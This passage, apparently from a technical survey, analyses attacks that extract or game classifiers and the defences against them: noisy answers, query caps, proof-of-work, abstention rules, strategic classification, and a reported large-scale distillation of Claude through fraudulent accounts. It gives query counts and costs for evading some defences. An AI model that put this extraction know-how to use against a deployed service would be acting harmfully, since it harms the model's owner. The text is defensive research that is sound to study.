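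The copy's 5% rate of disagreement with the defender overstates how much the defender has kept secret. Under an even split, the defender's own answers also differ 5% of the time when it answers the same random input twice.

An adversary can learn still more by repeating queries. If it sends each input five times, it sees both answers on 94% of the inputs where the classifiers disagree. It can then map the region of disagreement and look for inputs that both classifiers accept. To prevent this, the defender can use a pseudorandom function of the input to choose the classifier, so that the same input always gets the same answer. But the adversary would still get a new random choice of classifier by changing the last decimal place of a feature.

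The defender also needs two classifiers that differ, which is hard to achieve if both are accurate. On any input where they disagree, exactly one is wrong, so Δ cannot exceed the sum of their errors. If each errs on 1% of inputs, the adversary's error is at most 1%. In the Enron experiments, Vorobeychik and Li trained two filters on separate halves of the features and used each equally often. This made the adversary's copies less accurate, but the effect shrank as the defender used more training data and the filters presumably became more alike.

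If the defender uses more than two classifiers, the adversary can sometimes do better than copying one of them. Suppose three classifiers agree except that each differs from the other two on a separate 10% of inputs, and the defender uses each a third of the time. A copy of any one classifier has an error of 13.3%, while their majority vote has an error of 10%.

### Noise that ignores the input

The simplest way to randomise is to flip each label with a fixed probability ρ below 1/2. An adversary can undo this by sending each query several times and taking the majority answer. If the fraud filter flips 10% of its answers, the adversary can send each of the ten binary-search queries 17 times, or 170 queries in total, and keep the chance of any wrong majority below 5%.

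Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version. If an algorithm that constructs its inputs needs q queries without noise and fails with probability at most δ, an adversary can reach the same accuracy under noise, with a failure probability of at most 2δ, using

8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ) queries.

For a fixed ρ, noise therefore adds only a logarithmic factor in q. The constant in front also matters, rising from 12.5 for ρ = 0.1 to 200 for ρ = 0.4 and 20,000 for ρ = 0.49. But a defender that flips 40% of its labels barely provides a service, because a classifier with a 3% error rate would then give honest users the wrong answer about 41% of the time.

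Noise-tolerant algorithms need far fewer queries than repetition does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a halfspace over 64 features with ρ = 0.4, using one such algorithm that splits the problem into smaller ones with fewer features. They reached a geometric error of 0.0001 with 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65 at Amazon's price. The undefended halfspace took 900 queries, or nine cents, and the repetition bound would raise that to about 1.8 million queries, or $176.

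The repetition proof assumes that the defender flips a new coin for every query. If the defender stored its answers, or derived each flip from the input with a pseudorandom function, repeating a query would reveal nothing new. But the adversary could send a cluster of nearly identical inputs. Unless the cluster crosses the decision boundary, all its members have the same true label, and each gets its own flip. Fixing the noise for each input therefore stops the attack in the proof but doesn't prevent extraction, at least when the features are continuous and the adversary can make small changes to them.

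### Noise near the boundary

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2014) made the noise depend on the input. Their system learns a Gaussian distribution over halfspaces, chosen so that almost any draw from it is accurate. For each query, it draws a new halfspace and returns that halfspace's label.

The answers are reliable far from the boundary, where nearly all the halfspaces agree, and close to random near it. Suppose the random part of an input's score has standard deviation s. An input whose average score is 2s from the boundary gets the less common label 2.3% of the time. This rises to 16% at a distance of s and 50% on the boundary.

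The noise hinders an adversary that constructs its queries, because efficient query algorithms move ever closer to the boundary. At a small distance m from it, the more common label is only about 0.8·m/s more likely than the other. The number of repetitions needed to detect that difference grows as (s/m)², so a tenfold gain in precision requires about a hundred times as many queries. Without the noise, it requires about three more steps of binary search.

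In Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' tests on 15 datasets, the adversary's geometric error was typically ten times as large under this defence as under the alternatives, with no notable loss of accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that the best algorithms for constructed queries failed against it, because they generated inputs so close to the boundary that the defender gave the wrong label about half the time.

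They then defeated the defence with a much cruder attack. The adversary queries points drawn uniformly from a sphere, adds up the accepted ones and subtracts the rejected ones. Components perpendicular to the halfspace's weight vector tend to cancel, so the direction of the sum estimates the weights. The noise weakens this signal but doesn't reverse it.

The attack took at most 10,000 queries, or $1, to reach a geometric error of about 0.1, and around ten million, or $1,000, to reach about 0.001. But for a target error of 0.1 with 64 features and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem behind the attack requires over 100 million queries, even at the lowest noise level it allows. Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided the theorem's leading constant by 100 or 1,000 in their experiments, so its guarantee does not cover those runs.

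They correctly conclude that the defence is not secure against passive learning, but this understates its effect. By the attack's formula, the number of queries grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so a very precise copy takes many more queries, although a rough one still takes few. If inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, a halfspace with a geometric error of 0.1 disagrees with the original on only about 3% of them.

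Zheng and colleagues also concentrated noise near the boundary and used differential privacy to set its amount. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that the extraction rate in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments could still approach 90% after many queries. All such defences hurt honest users near the boundary, who receive a nearly random label unless the defender withholds it instead.

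### Answers about pairs of inputs

A defender can also reveal less by answering narrower queries. Regulators increasingly want outside auditors to check classifiers for bias, but an auditor who can query labels freely can also extract the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the auditor submit data for one person from each protected group and receive only the differences between their labels.

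With two groups and labels of 1 for accept and 0 for reject, each answer is 1, 0 or −1. However the auditor pairs people up, the average answer is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

An answer of 1 reveals that the defender accepted the first person and rejected the second, and −1 reveals the reverse. Ajarra and Basu claim that such answers do not directly reveal individual labels, but this is true only of an answer of 0. Suppose the acceptance rates are 60% and 50% and the auditor pairs people at random. Half the answers are then non-zero and reveal two labels each, so the auditor learns an average of one label per query, the same as by asking for labels directly.

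An auditor free to choose the pairs can do even better. Once it knows one accepted person from the first group, it can pair that person with anyone from the second. An answer of 0 then means the second person is accepted and 1 means they are rejected, so every further query is an ordinary membership query. Ajarra and Basu prevent this by drawing pairs from a distribution fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that such restrictions matter. For a halfspace through the origin, x and −x always have opposite labels, so a query on that pair reveals both.

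They also present a theorem that recovering the model from these answers is NP-hard, but the proof concerns a different problem. That problem is to decide, given a finite list of candidate classifiers and a finite list of permitted queries, whether some set of at most B queries can tell all the candidates apart. This is equivalent to the test cover problem, in which a doctor wants the smallest set of available tests that distinguishes every pair of diseases on a list. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard.

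An adversary can extract the classifier without finding the smallest set of queries that identifies it. If the lists contain 1,000 candidates and 500 queries, the adversary can send all 500 and compare the answers with each candidate's, which takes at most 500,000 comparisons. If 500 queries are too many, it can choose the most informative query at each step and usually finish with far fewer. Finding the best sequence of ordinary membership queries is also NP-complete, but halfspaces are still not hard to extract.

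NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, whereas secrecy requires extraction to be infeasible for nearly every choice of the secret. Cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of RSA, provide this stronger guarantee.

In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, queries about pairs ruled out fewer candidate models than label queries did. But their auditor chose its queries to learn the differences between groups, so the experiments do not show how much an adversary would learn by choosing pairs to identify the model.

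### Limiting the number of queries

A defender can limit how much its answers reveal by giving fewer of them. *OML* (2024), which describes a scheme for distributing models while their owners keep control of their use, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited queries and computing power. It then uses learning theory to set a cap of c·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² answers, where c is a constant. The owner must stay below this cap to keep an adversary from learning the model to within ε.

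The cap is necessary but far from sufficient. For d = 64, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 670,000 answers if c is 1. The formula assumes random inputs, but an adversary that constructs its inputs needs only about 900 queries to copy a halfspace over 64 features much more closely. Many honest business customers would exceed a safe cap for such a classifier within a day.

*QUEEN* (2024) applies a similar calculation only to queries that the defender considers sensitive, and limits how many of them receive the classifier's true output. This spares ordinary users from altered answers, provided the defender can recognise a sensitive query.

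A defender can also make each query require more computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require users to solve a computational puzzle before they can read each answer. The puzzles get harder as a user's queries reveal more information, as measured with tools from differential privacy. They report that this can multiply an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 without changing any answers. The defense would do more against attacks that need millions of queries than against extraction of a halfspace. Even if every puzzle took ten seconds, an attacker who needed 900 queries to extract a halfspace would spend only two and a half hours on the puzzles.

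Other defenders monitor queries for signs of extraction. There are theoretical limits to what this monitoring can guarantee, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers attacks spread over several sources.

### Defences that do not rely on strange queries

Many defences assume that an adversary's queries don't resemble natural inputs, so they give worse answers to queries that look unnatural. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is increasingly unreliable because attackers now have access to large and varied datasets. Its defence replaces the original model with one meant to be harder to copy.

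During training, the defender simulates an attack. It crops, flips and recolours its own training images and uses the results as stand-ins for the adversary's queries. It then alternates between two steps.

- It trains a simulated copy to match the new model's answers on the distorted images.
- It adjusts the new model to match the original on the undistorted images while disagreeing with the simulated copy on the distorted ones.

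The defender trains several models with different architectures in this way and returns the average of their outputs. Cheng and colleagues report that this ensemble stays useful to honest users and resists extraction in a range of settings.

Replacing the original model with a new one cannot stop an adversary that has natural inputs, enough queries and a good learning algorithm from closely copying the original. The new model must still agree with the original on most natural inputs to stay accurate for honest users. If the two models agree on 98% of these inputs, and the adversary's copy agrees with the new model on 97%, then the copy agrees with the original on at least 95%. The defence must therefore make the new model harder to learn, so that the adversary needs more queries or a better architecture to reach 97%.

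How well it does this depends on the simulated attacker. Cheng and colleagues choose the attacker's architecture, training procedure and images, and a real adversary may choose differently. Their theoretical analysis bounds how well the trained models generalise and the effect of a shift in the query distribution. It does not prove a minimum number of queries that every adversary would need, which would require a different kind of proof.

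### Distillation of language models

The largest extraction campaigns that a company has described involve generative models, which produce text instead of choosing a category. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its model Claude. It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own.

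The technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic notes that laboratories commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The alleged aim was to acquire Claude's capabilities, which is closer to what Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy extraction than to faithful copying.

The query bounds for classifiers do not apply here, because a reply of several hundred words carries far more information than a one-bit label, and the adversary does not need a copy that gives the same reply to every prompt. A limit on each account would have achieved little, since sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of only about 670 per account. To enforce a limit on the total, the defender must identify which accounts belong to the same adversary.

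*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) groups the defences for language models by what they inspect or change. Some examine the stream of queries before the model answers. Others alter the replies to make them less useful as training data, a technique called anti-distillation. A third group hides a signal in the replies and later tests a suspect model for traces of it. This can help a defender prove that a competitor copied its model, but only after the copy exists.

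## The gaming adversary, who already knows the classifier

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about the filter, including the weight it gives each word. The spammer can therefore calculate which changes will get a message through, without sending test messages, and only has to decide whether those changes are worth making.

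The filter is a naive Bayes model, which adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message is 5 above the threshold, and the spammer can add innocent words that lower the total by 2, 1.5, 1 and 1. The first three lower it by only 4.5, so the spammer needs all four. In the main experiment, each added word lowers the spammer's utility by 1 and a delivered message raises it by 20, so the spammer gives up on any message that would need more than 20 added words. If words lower utility by different amounts, finding the set that gets the message through with the smallest loss is NP-hard, but dynamic programming can get as close to the smallest loss as the spammer likes.

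The defender can run the same calculation. For each incoming message, the revised filter computes which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, treating a blocked legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

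| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 94 | 2 |
| Original | adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Revised | adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Original | swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Revised | swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the original filter, and the revised filter reversed the effect. But the spammer in this test had adapted only to the original filter and did not respond to the revised one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the results kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers used the innocent words, the filter treated those words as suspicious. Spammers then dropped them, and the filter came to treat them as innocent again.

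### When both sides keep adapting

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. They found that the defender has to randomise, because an attacker facing a fixed threshold would choose the most profitable attack just below it.

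In this model, an attacker who is detected keeps the reward from the attack but loses a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the possible attacks are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the defender detects them with probability 0, 30% and 60% respectively, each attack leaves the attacker with 2 on average, so none is better than the others. The defender can produce these probabilities by choosing at random among three rules: flag everything worth 5 or more (30% of the time), flag only attacks worth 8 (30%), or flag nothing (40%).

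Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, object that a bank fraudster who is caught often loses the reward. Their model allows any gains and losses, and several types of attacker that the defender cannot tell apart. The defender's best strategy is still to choose at random among threshold rules, which maximises the average payoff that the defender can guarantee. This guarantee therefore holds even if attackers know the probabilities, as long as they cannot see which threshold the defender has drawn.

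### Publishing the rule and raising the bar

People who face a classifier are not always attackers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school uses the number of books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, and note that it need not be dishonest or against any rule.

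In their model, the defender first publishes a classifier f. A person with features x then chooses the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. The defender wants to classify people correctly according to their original features and chooses f with their response in mind. Economists call a game in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game.

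Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants with a score of at least 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.2. If the lender publishes a cut of 0.6, everyone from 0.4 up can reach it. If it publishes 0.8 instead, only those from 0.6 up can, which restores the intended cut. (An applicant for whom cost and gain are equal is assumed to make the change.)

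If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the cut reduces wrong decisions from 20% to none but does not reduce the amount spent on gaming. Unqualified applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 spend 0.5 each on average under the lower cut, and qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 spend the same average amount under the higher cut to show that they are qualified.

The method also requires a scale that extends far enough above the lender's intended cutoff. If the lender wanted only applicants above 0.9 and scores stopped at 1, even a published cutoff of 1 would admit everyone whose original score was at least 0.8.

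A lender can prevent this spending if it tolerates some errors. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies published rules that accept people with a stated probability. In the lending example, the probability could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7. Each extra unit of score is then worth at most 5, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by changing their score. The lender makes the wrong decision on 5% of applicants.

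With many features, Hardt and colleagues' solution depends on the cost function. They call the cost of changing features x to y separable if it has the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), as when each set of features has a price and a person pays the difference. The defender can then do as well with a threshold on c₂ as with any other classifier, because people can move between feature sets with the same price at no cost. Finding the best threshold from labelled examples is a one-dimensional search, which is easy even if the true classifier is computationally hard to learn.

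Getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard for general costs, even if the defender knows everyone's correct label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, which are classifiers that no single small change improves.

### When costs differ between people

No single cutoff works if some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others. Suppose raising a score by one unit takes 5 units of effort for half the applicants and 10 for the other half, perhaps because the second group has less money or time.

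| Published cut | Accepted at 5 per unit | Accepted at 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | from 0.5 | from 0.6 |
| 0.8 | from 0.6 | from 0.7 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender turns away qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.7 who face the higher cost. With a cutoff of 0.7, it accepts unqualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 who face the lower cost. Using a separate cutoff for each cost level would fix both errors, but the lender would need to know each person's costs, and it might be illegal to hold people to different standards.

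*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) treats costs as unknown to the defender and possibly different for every person. The defender can no longer calculate the best rule in advance, so it adjusts the rule over many rounds as it sees how people respond.

### Honest effort

All these calculations assume that raising a score does not make an applicant more likely to repay. If applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.6 may have become a good borrower. A published cut of 0.6 then gives applicants a useful target, and a cut of 0.8 turns away those who would have improved enough to qualify.

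The score changes by the same amount either way, so the lender cannot tell from it whether to count the change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan study the case in which effort changes the true label, where a good rule encourages the right kind of effort instead of blocking every response. Dalvi and colleagues study the opposite case, in which spammers add words that never make their spam legitimate.

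### Why these models do not count queries

A gaming adversary already knows the classifier, so it doesn't need the queries that a learning adversary uses to find out about it. Once a loan applicant knows the lender's cutoff, no answer from the lender could improve the applicant's choice. The applicant still faces the cost of changing the features and the computation needed to find the least costly change. Gaikwad does count a gaming adversary's queries, but these are repeated attempts to be accepted by a defender that sometimes withholds its answer, and the adversary learns nothing about the boundary from them.

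Learning the classifier may take few queries. As with the fraud filter, ten queries would locate the lender's cut to within 0.001, so an applicant who could make them would overspend by less than 0.005. If costs are separable and publicly known, a defender who hides Hardt and colleagues' classifier hides only one number, the threshold on c₂. This supports their argument that secrecy is unreliable because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions.

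But a loan applicant usually cannot submit ten test applications, and has to guess the rule from other people's results.

### Guessing the rule from examples

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who hides a classifier designed to withstand gaming. Applicants estimate the classifier from some labelled examples, then change their features so that the estimated classifier would accept them. The "price of opacity" is the defender's error when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error when they know the true classifier. If this difference is positive, the defender would have a lower error by publishing the classifier.

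In the lending example, the price depends on whether the lender has already raised the cutoff and whether applicants guess too low or too high.

| True cut | Applicants believe | Accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 (published) | from 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | from 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | from 0.62 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 (published) | from 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | from 0.60 | 0% |
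| 0.6 | 0.62 | from 0.42 | 18% |

In the second row, qualified applicants raise their scores to 0.78 and fall just short of the cutoff. An error over 2% of the scale changes the outcome for 20% of applicants, because everyone who games the rule ends up in the small region where the estimate is wrong. Collecting more examples doesn't necessarily help, since even a tiny underestimate has the same effect.

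In the fifth row, the same kind of mistake helps the lender, because the people who fall short are unqualified. Hiding the rule can therefore help a defender whose rule doesn't account for gaming, but hurt a defender whose rule does.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule instead of publishing it can only turn acceptances into rejections. Let E be the set of people whose outcome changes. Hiding the rule corrects a mistake for some of them and creates one for the rest. The first group was misclassified under the published rule, so its share of the population is at most that rule's error rate. The price of opacity is therefore positive whenever E's share of the population is more than twice that error rate.

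They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, with Hardt and colleagues' algorithm as the defender. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few examples, the hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom a published rule would have accepted.

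Simulated applicants with few social connections were harmed most, because applicants learned about the classifier from the results of others in their network. One applicant would have been accepted without any changes, but almost all her neighbours had been rejected. Her estimate of the classifier was so far off that the changes she made led to her rejection.

The loan records are real, but the applicants' responses are simulated. In the main simulations, applicants aim exactly at their estimated boundary, whereas a cautious person would aim higher. In the second row of the table, aiming 0.02 above the estimate costs an extra 0.1 and is enough to pass. The losses also depend on the defender not knowing how applicants will misjudge the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a defender who can predict the applicants' estimates can allow for them and learn a good classifier in the usual way.

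### Releasing part of the truth

A defender can also truthfully reveal part of its rule, for example that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who share the same prior probabilities for which classifier the defender is using. The defender announces a set of classifiers that must include the true one. Applicants rule out those outside the set, rescale the remaining probabilities, and choose the change that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

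In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and applicants who score at least 1.9 are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each unit they change their score. The best cutoff the defender can publish is 2, the top of the scale. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it without a net loss, so the defender classifies only 55% of applicants correctly.

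Now suppose applicants think the cut is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, and the defender confirms only that it is one of the two. Scoring 2 instead of 1.8 raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.1. The extra cost is more than that for anyone below 1.9, so no unqualified applicant moves to 2. Those above 1.9 can reach 2 at a cost of less than 0.1, so they do. Because the true cut is 2, the defender classifies everyone correctly.

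This example shows that hiding the rule can work better than publishing it. Cohen and colleagues present it as a benefit of partial disclosure, but the announcement tells applicants nothing new, because they already considered only those two cuts. Partial disclosure does better than either option under a different prior. Suppose applicants also assign a 50% probability to a cut of 1 and halve the other two probabilities. Reaching 2 then improves their chance of acceptance by only 0.05, so qualified applicants between 1.9 and 1.95 do not try, and the defender wrongly rejects 2.5% of all applicants. If the defender truthfully announces that the cut is not 1, applicants return to the original probabilities and those errors disappear.

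The benefit depends on applicants being mostly wrong about the rule. Cohen and colleagues justify the prior by saying that applicants form it from the classifier's past use. But applicants who saw a few rejections at 1.85 would learn that the cutoff is not 1.8, and would then have a reason to go to 2.

Uncertainty also makes both sides' calculations harder. For some sets of n possible classifiers, an applicant needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n calls to a routine that finds the easiest way to satisfy a chosen group of them. For the defender, choosing what to release is NP-hard under arbitrary priors, even with a single score, but Cohen and colleagues solve it efficiently for uniform priors.

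### Abstaining against an informed adversary

A defender can withhold some decisions instead of hiding the rule. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a defender who publishes a classifier and the set of inputs on which the defender will abstain. An adversary gains only from acceptance, so it makes the change that gets it accepted with the least effort, if acceptance is worth at least that effort. The defender loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention, and cannot change the classifier. The adversary can change only what the classifier sees, so the model excludes honest improvement.

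Without manipulation, the best rule is to abstain wherever the chance of a wrong decision is greater than c. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that when people manipulate their features, the defender can keep this rule for inputs the classifier rejects, since nobody changes their features to get rejected, and has to change it only for inputs the classifier accepts.

They also prove that the option to abstain never makes the defender worse off, because the defender can choose not to use it. In a third theorem, they prove that for classifiers that rank people sensibly, the best rule under manipulation cannot abstain on just some of the inputs where the ordinary rule abstains and nowhere else. This is weaker than the paper's summary that defenders facing manipulation abstain more, because the two rules may abstain on different inputs.

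In their worked case, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Applicants qualify at 0 or above, and the classifier accepts at the same threshold. The defender abstains when a score is within T of 0, and K is the farthest anyone will move a score. For K up to 2, the results are as follows.

| Defender's policy | Who gets accepted | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | from −K | K/4 |
| Abstain with T = K (best if c < 0.5) | from 0 | cK/4 |
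| Abstain with T = K/2 (best if c > 0.5) | from −K/2 | K/8 |

With K = 1 and c = 0.2, abstaining reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0.05. Unqualified applicants can no longer reach an accepted score, so they stop trying. Qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1, who previously did not need to change them, now have to raise them to 1.

The defender could do better by moving the classifier's cut from 0 to K and never abstaining. Qualified applicants would still reach the cut, unqualified ones would not, and the loss would be zero. In this case, the benefit comes from raising the cut, and abstention only adds the cost of reviewing applicants the defender could have rejected. The result is useful to a defender who cannot alter the classifier, such as a bank that buys it from a supplier but can add its own review stage.

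Alkarmi and colleagues also ran simulations in which the score does not fully determine who is qualified. Abstention reduced the harm from manipulation most when changing a score was moderately difficult, and the benefit shrank as the score became less reliable. Even when the score fully determines who is qualified, abstention can increase the average amount by which unqualified applicants change their scores. This happens for c below 0.5 when K is between about 2.8 and 4, because those who can still reach the accepted range must change their scores more to get there.

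Abstaining too readily can also hurt the people being classified. In the simulations of multi-stage screening in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), some agents reached a lower stage on average when the classifier abstained more readily near its boundary.

Alkarmi and colleagues' adversary already knows the classifier and the value of T, so it learns nothing from an abstention. An adversary still learning the classifier could use one as evidence that the boundary is near.

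## One abstention rule against both adversaries

In a September 2026 paper, Gaikwad asks when a defender that may face either adversary should abstain. The defender cannot change the classifier or give a false label. It can only withhold answers, including at most a fraction α of the answers to ordinary traffic. Abstaining near the boundary stops a gaming adversary, much as in Alkarmi and colleagues' model, but a learning adversary can tell from each abstention that the boundary is close. Gaikwad argues that on hard distributions no fixed rule works against both.

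The paper compares two extreme rules. Under random abstention, the defender withholds each answer with probability α, regardless of the input. Under boundary abstention, it withholds the answer when the input lies within distance δ of the boundary, and it sets δ so that this band contains a fraction α of the traffic.

The fraud filter accepts payments that score below b = 0.637. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α = 0.3. Under random abstention, the bank sends 30% of payments at every score to review. Under boundary abstention, δ is 0.15, so the bank reviews every payment that scores between 0.487 and 0.787 and accepts or rejects the rest without review.

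### The claimed effect on each adversary

In the model, a gaming adversary succeeds if the defender accepts at least one input within δ_G of the boundary, where δ_G is the farthest the adversary can reach. Suppose a fraudster can push a payment's score at most 0.1 below the threshold, to 0.537. Boundary abstention covers every score the fraudster can reach, so no attempt succeeds. Under random abstention, each attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.8%.

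For a learning adversary, Gaikwad gives these query counts, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

- Random abstention: d · θ · log(1/ε) / (1 − α)
- Boundary abstention: d · log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension and θ is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how slowly the region of doubt shrinks. In the worst case θ is about 1/ε. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.3, random abstention would then require about 143 times as many queries from the adversary. Gaikwad acknowledges that the gap disappears in easier cases, such as halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, where θ stays bounded.

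The upper bound for random abstention comes from an adversary that ignores every abstention and runs CAL, the disagreement-based learner, on the labels it receives. The upper bound for boundary abstention comes from a binary search.

### Why neither rule can imitate the other

Gaikwad also proves that the two rules are Blackwell-incomparable. In David Blackwell's framework, one source of information is at least as informative as another if someone who sees only its answers can convert them, possibly using coin flips, into answers with the same distribution as the other's. Two sources are incomparable if neither conversion is possible. The proof needs only thresholds, and the fraud filter with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.15 illustrates it.

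No converter can turn boundary abstention into random abstention. The defender abstains on a query at 0.45 if b is 0.5, and on a query at 0.85 if b is 0.8. To imitate random abstention, the converter has to turn "abstain" into "accept" 70% of the time in the first case, and the same "abstain" into "reject" 70% of the time in the second. It can't do both, because the two probabilities add up to 140%.

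*From random abstention to boundary abstention.* The filter accepts a query with score 0.175 whether b is 0.25 or 0.75, so random abstention gives the same mix of answers in both cases. Boundary abstention gives "abstain" when b is 0.25 and "accept" when b is 0.75. A converter that receives the same mix of answers in both cases cannot reproduce this difference.

Incomparability concerns the answer to a single query, so it does not imply a large difference in the number of queries needed. An adversary facing random abstention can determine what boundary abstention would have returned at a score x by obtaining the labels at x − δ and x + δ. If the labels match, x is outside the band and has that label; otherwise, x is inside the band. Obtaining two labels takes about 2.9 queries on average at α = 0.3, so for thresholds, the numbers of queries needed under the two rules differ by at most a small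 constant factor.

### Mixing the rules

A defender can flip a coin for each query, using random abstention with probability λ and boundary abstention otherwise. If δ is at least δ_G, a gaming adversary then needs 1/(λ(1 − α)) attempts on average. For the learning adversary, Gaikwad takes the smaller of two counts:

- d · θ · log(1/ε) / (1 − α), by ignoring abstentions
- d · log(1/ε) / ((1 − λ)(1 − α)), by using them

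In the second strategy, the adversary repeats a query until it can tell whether the coin or the boundary caused an abstention. With α = 0.3, ε = 0.01, θ = 100 and all constants set to 1, the formulas give the following trade-off.

| λ | Gaming adversary's average attempts | Learning adversary's queries, as a multiple of d·log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never succeeds | 1 |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
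| 0.9 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 143 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 143 |

(At λ = 0 the defender never flips a coin, so the adversary has nothing to disentangle and the factor 1/(1 − α) drops out.)

On these figures, no mixture improves on another against both adversaries, so the defender has to choose which adversary to hinder. Gaikwad does not claim, however, that mixtures are the best possible rules.

### Binary search also works under random abstention

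The claimed gap for the learning adversary does not survive a check of the proofs. (The objections come from that check, not from a published rebuttal.)

Gaikwad's binary search relies on the regularity assumption that there are d directions along which every classifier in the class switches at most once between reject and accept. Halfspaces meet this condition because a straight line crosses a hyperplane at most once. Along each direction, the adversary queries the midpoint of the interval that must contain the switch. It halves the interval each time it receives a label, and stops searching in that direction when it receives an abstention, because the boundary must then be within δ of the query.

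In this search, the adversary narrows down b almost entirely from labels. Suppose δ is 0.0005 and b is 0.637. The first seven queries, from 0.5 to 0.6328, all return labels. The eighth, at about 0.6367, returns an abstention and ends the search. Without abstention, the adversary would have needed ten queries for similar precision, so boundary abstention saved it two queries.

Under random abstention, the adversary can run the same search and repeat each withheld query until it gets a label. Each label takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, or 1.43 at α = 0.3, so ten labels take about 14 queries. If the defender always gave the same answer to the same input, the adversary could change the score slightly instead of repeating the query. In general, the search takes about d·log₂(1/ε)/(1 − α) queries, which does not depend on θ.

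Gaikwad's own lower bound for boundary abstention limits how much the abstentions can help the adversary. It uses classifiers that compare each of d scores with its own threshold. There are about (1/ε)^d such classifiers at precision ε, and an answer with three possible values carries at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so boundary abstention can shorten the search by at most a factor of 1.58. With α = 0.3, the two rules differ by at most a factor of about 2.3 on this class.

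For the same class, θ can be misleading when the adversary constructs its own queries. Suppose a bank accepts a payment when x₁ < b₁ and x₂ < b₂, and 1,000 natural payments lie evenly along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. For each of these payments, some choice of b₁ and b₂ accepts it and rejects the rest, so an adversary restricted to them may have to query nearly all of them. An adversary that constructs its queries can set x₂ to 0 and find b₁ in ten queries, then set x₁ to 0 and find b₂ in ten more. If the filter abstains at random on 30% of queries, the total rises from 20 to about 29, still far below the nearly 1,000 that the restricted adversary may need.

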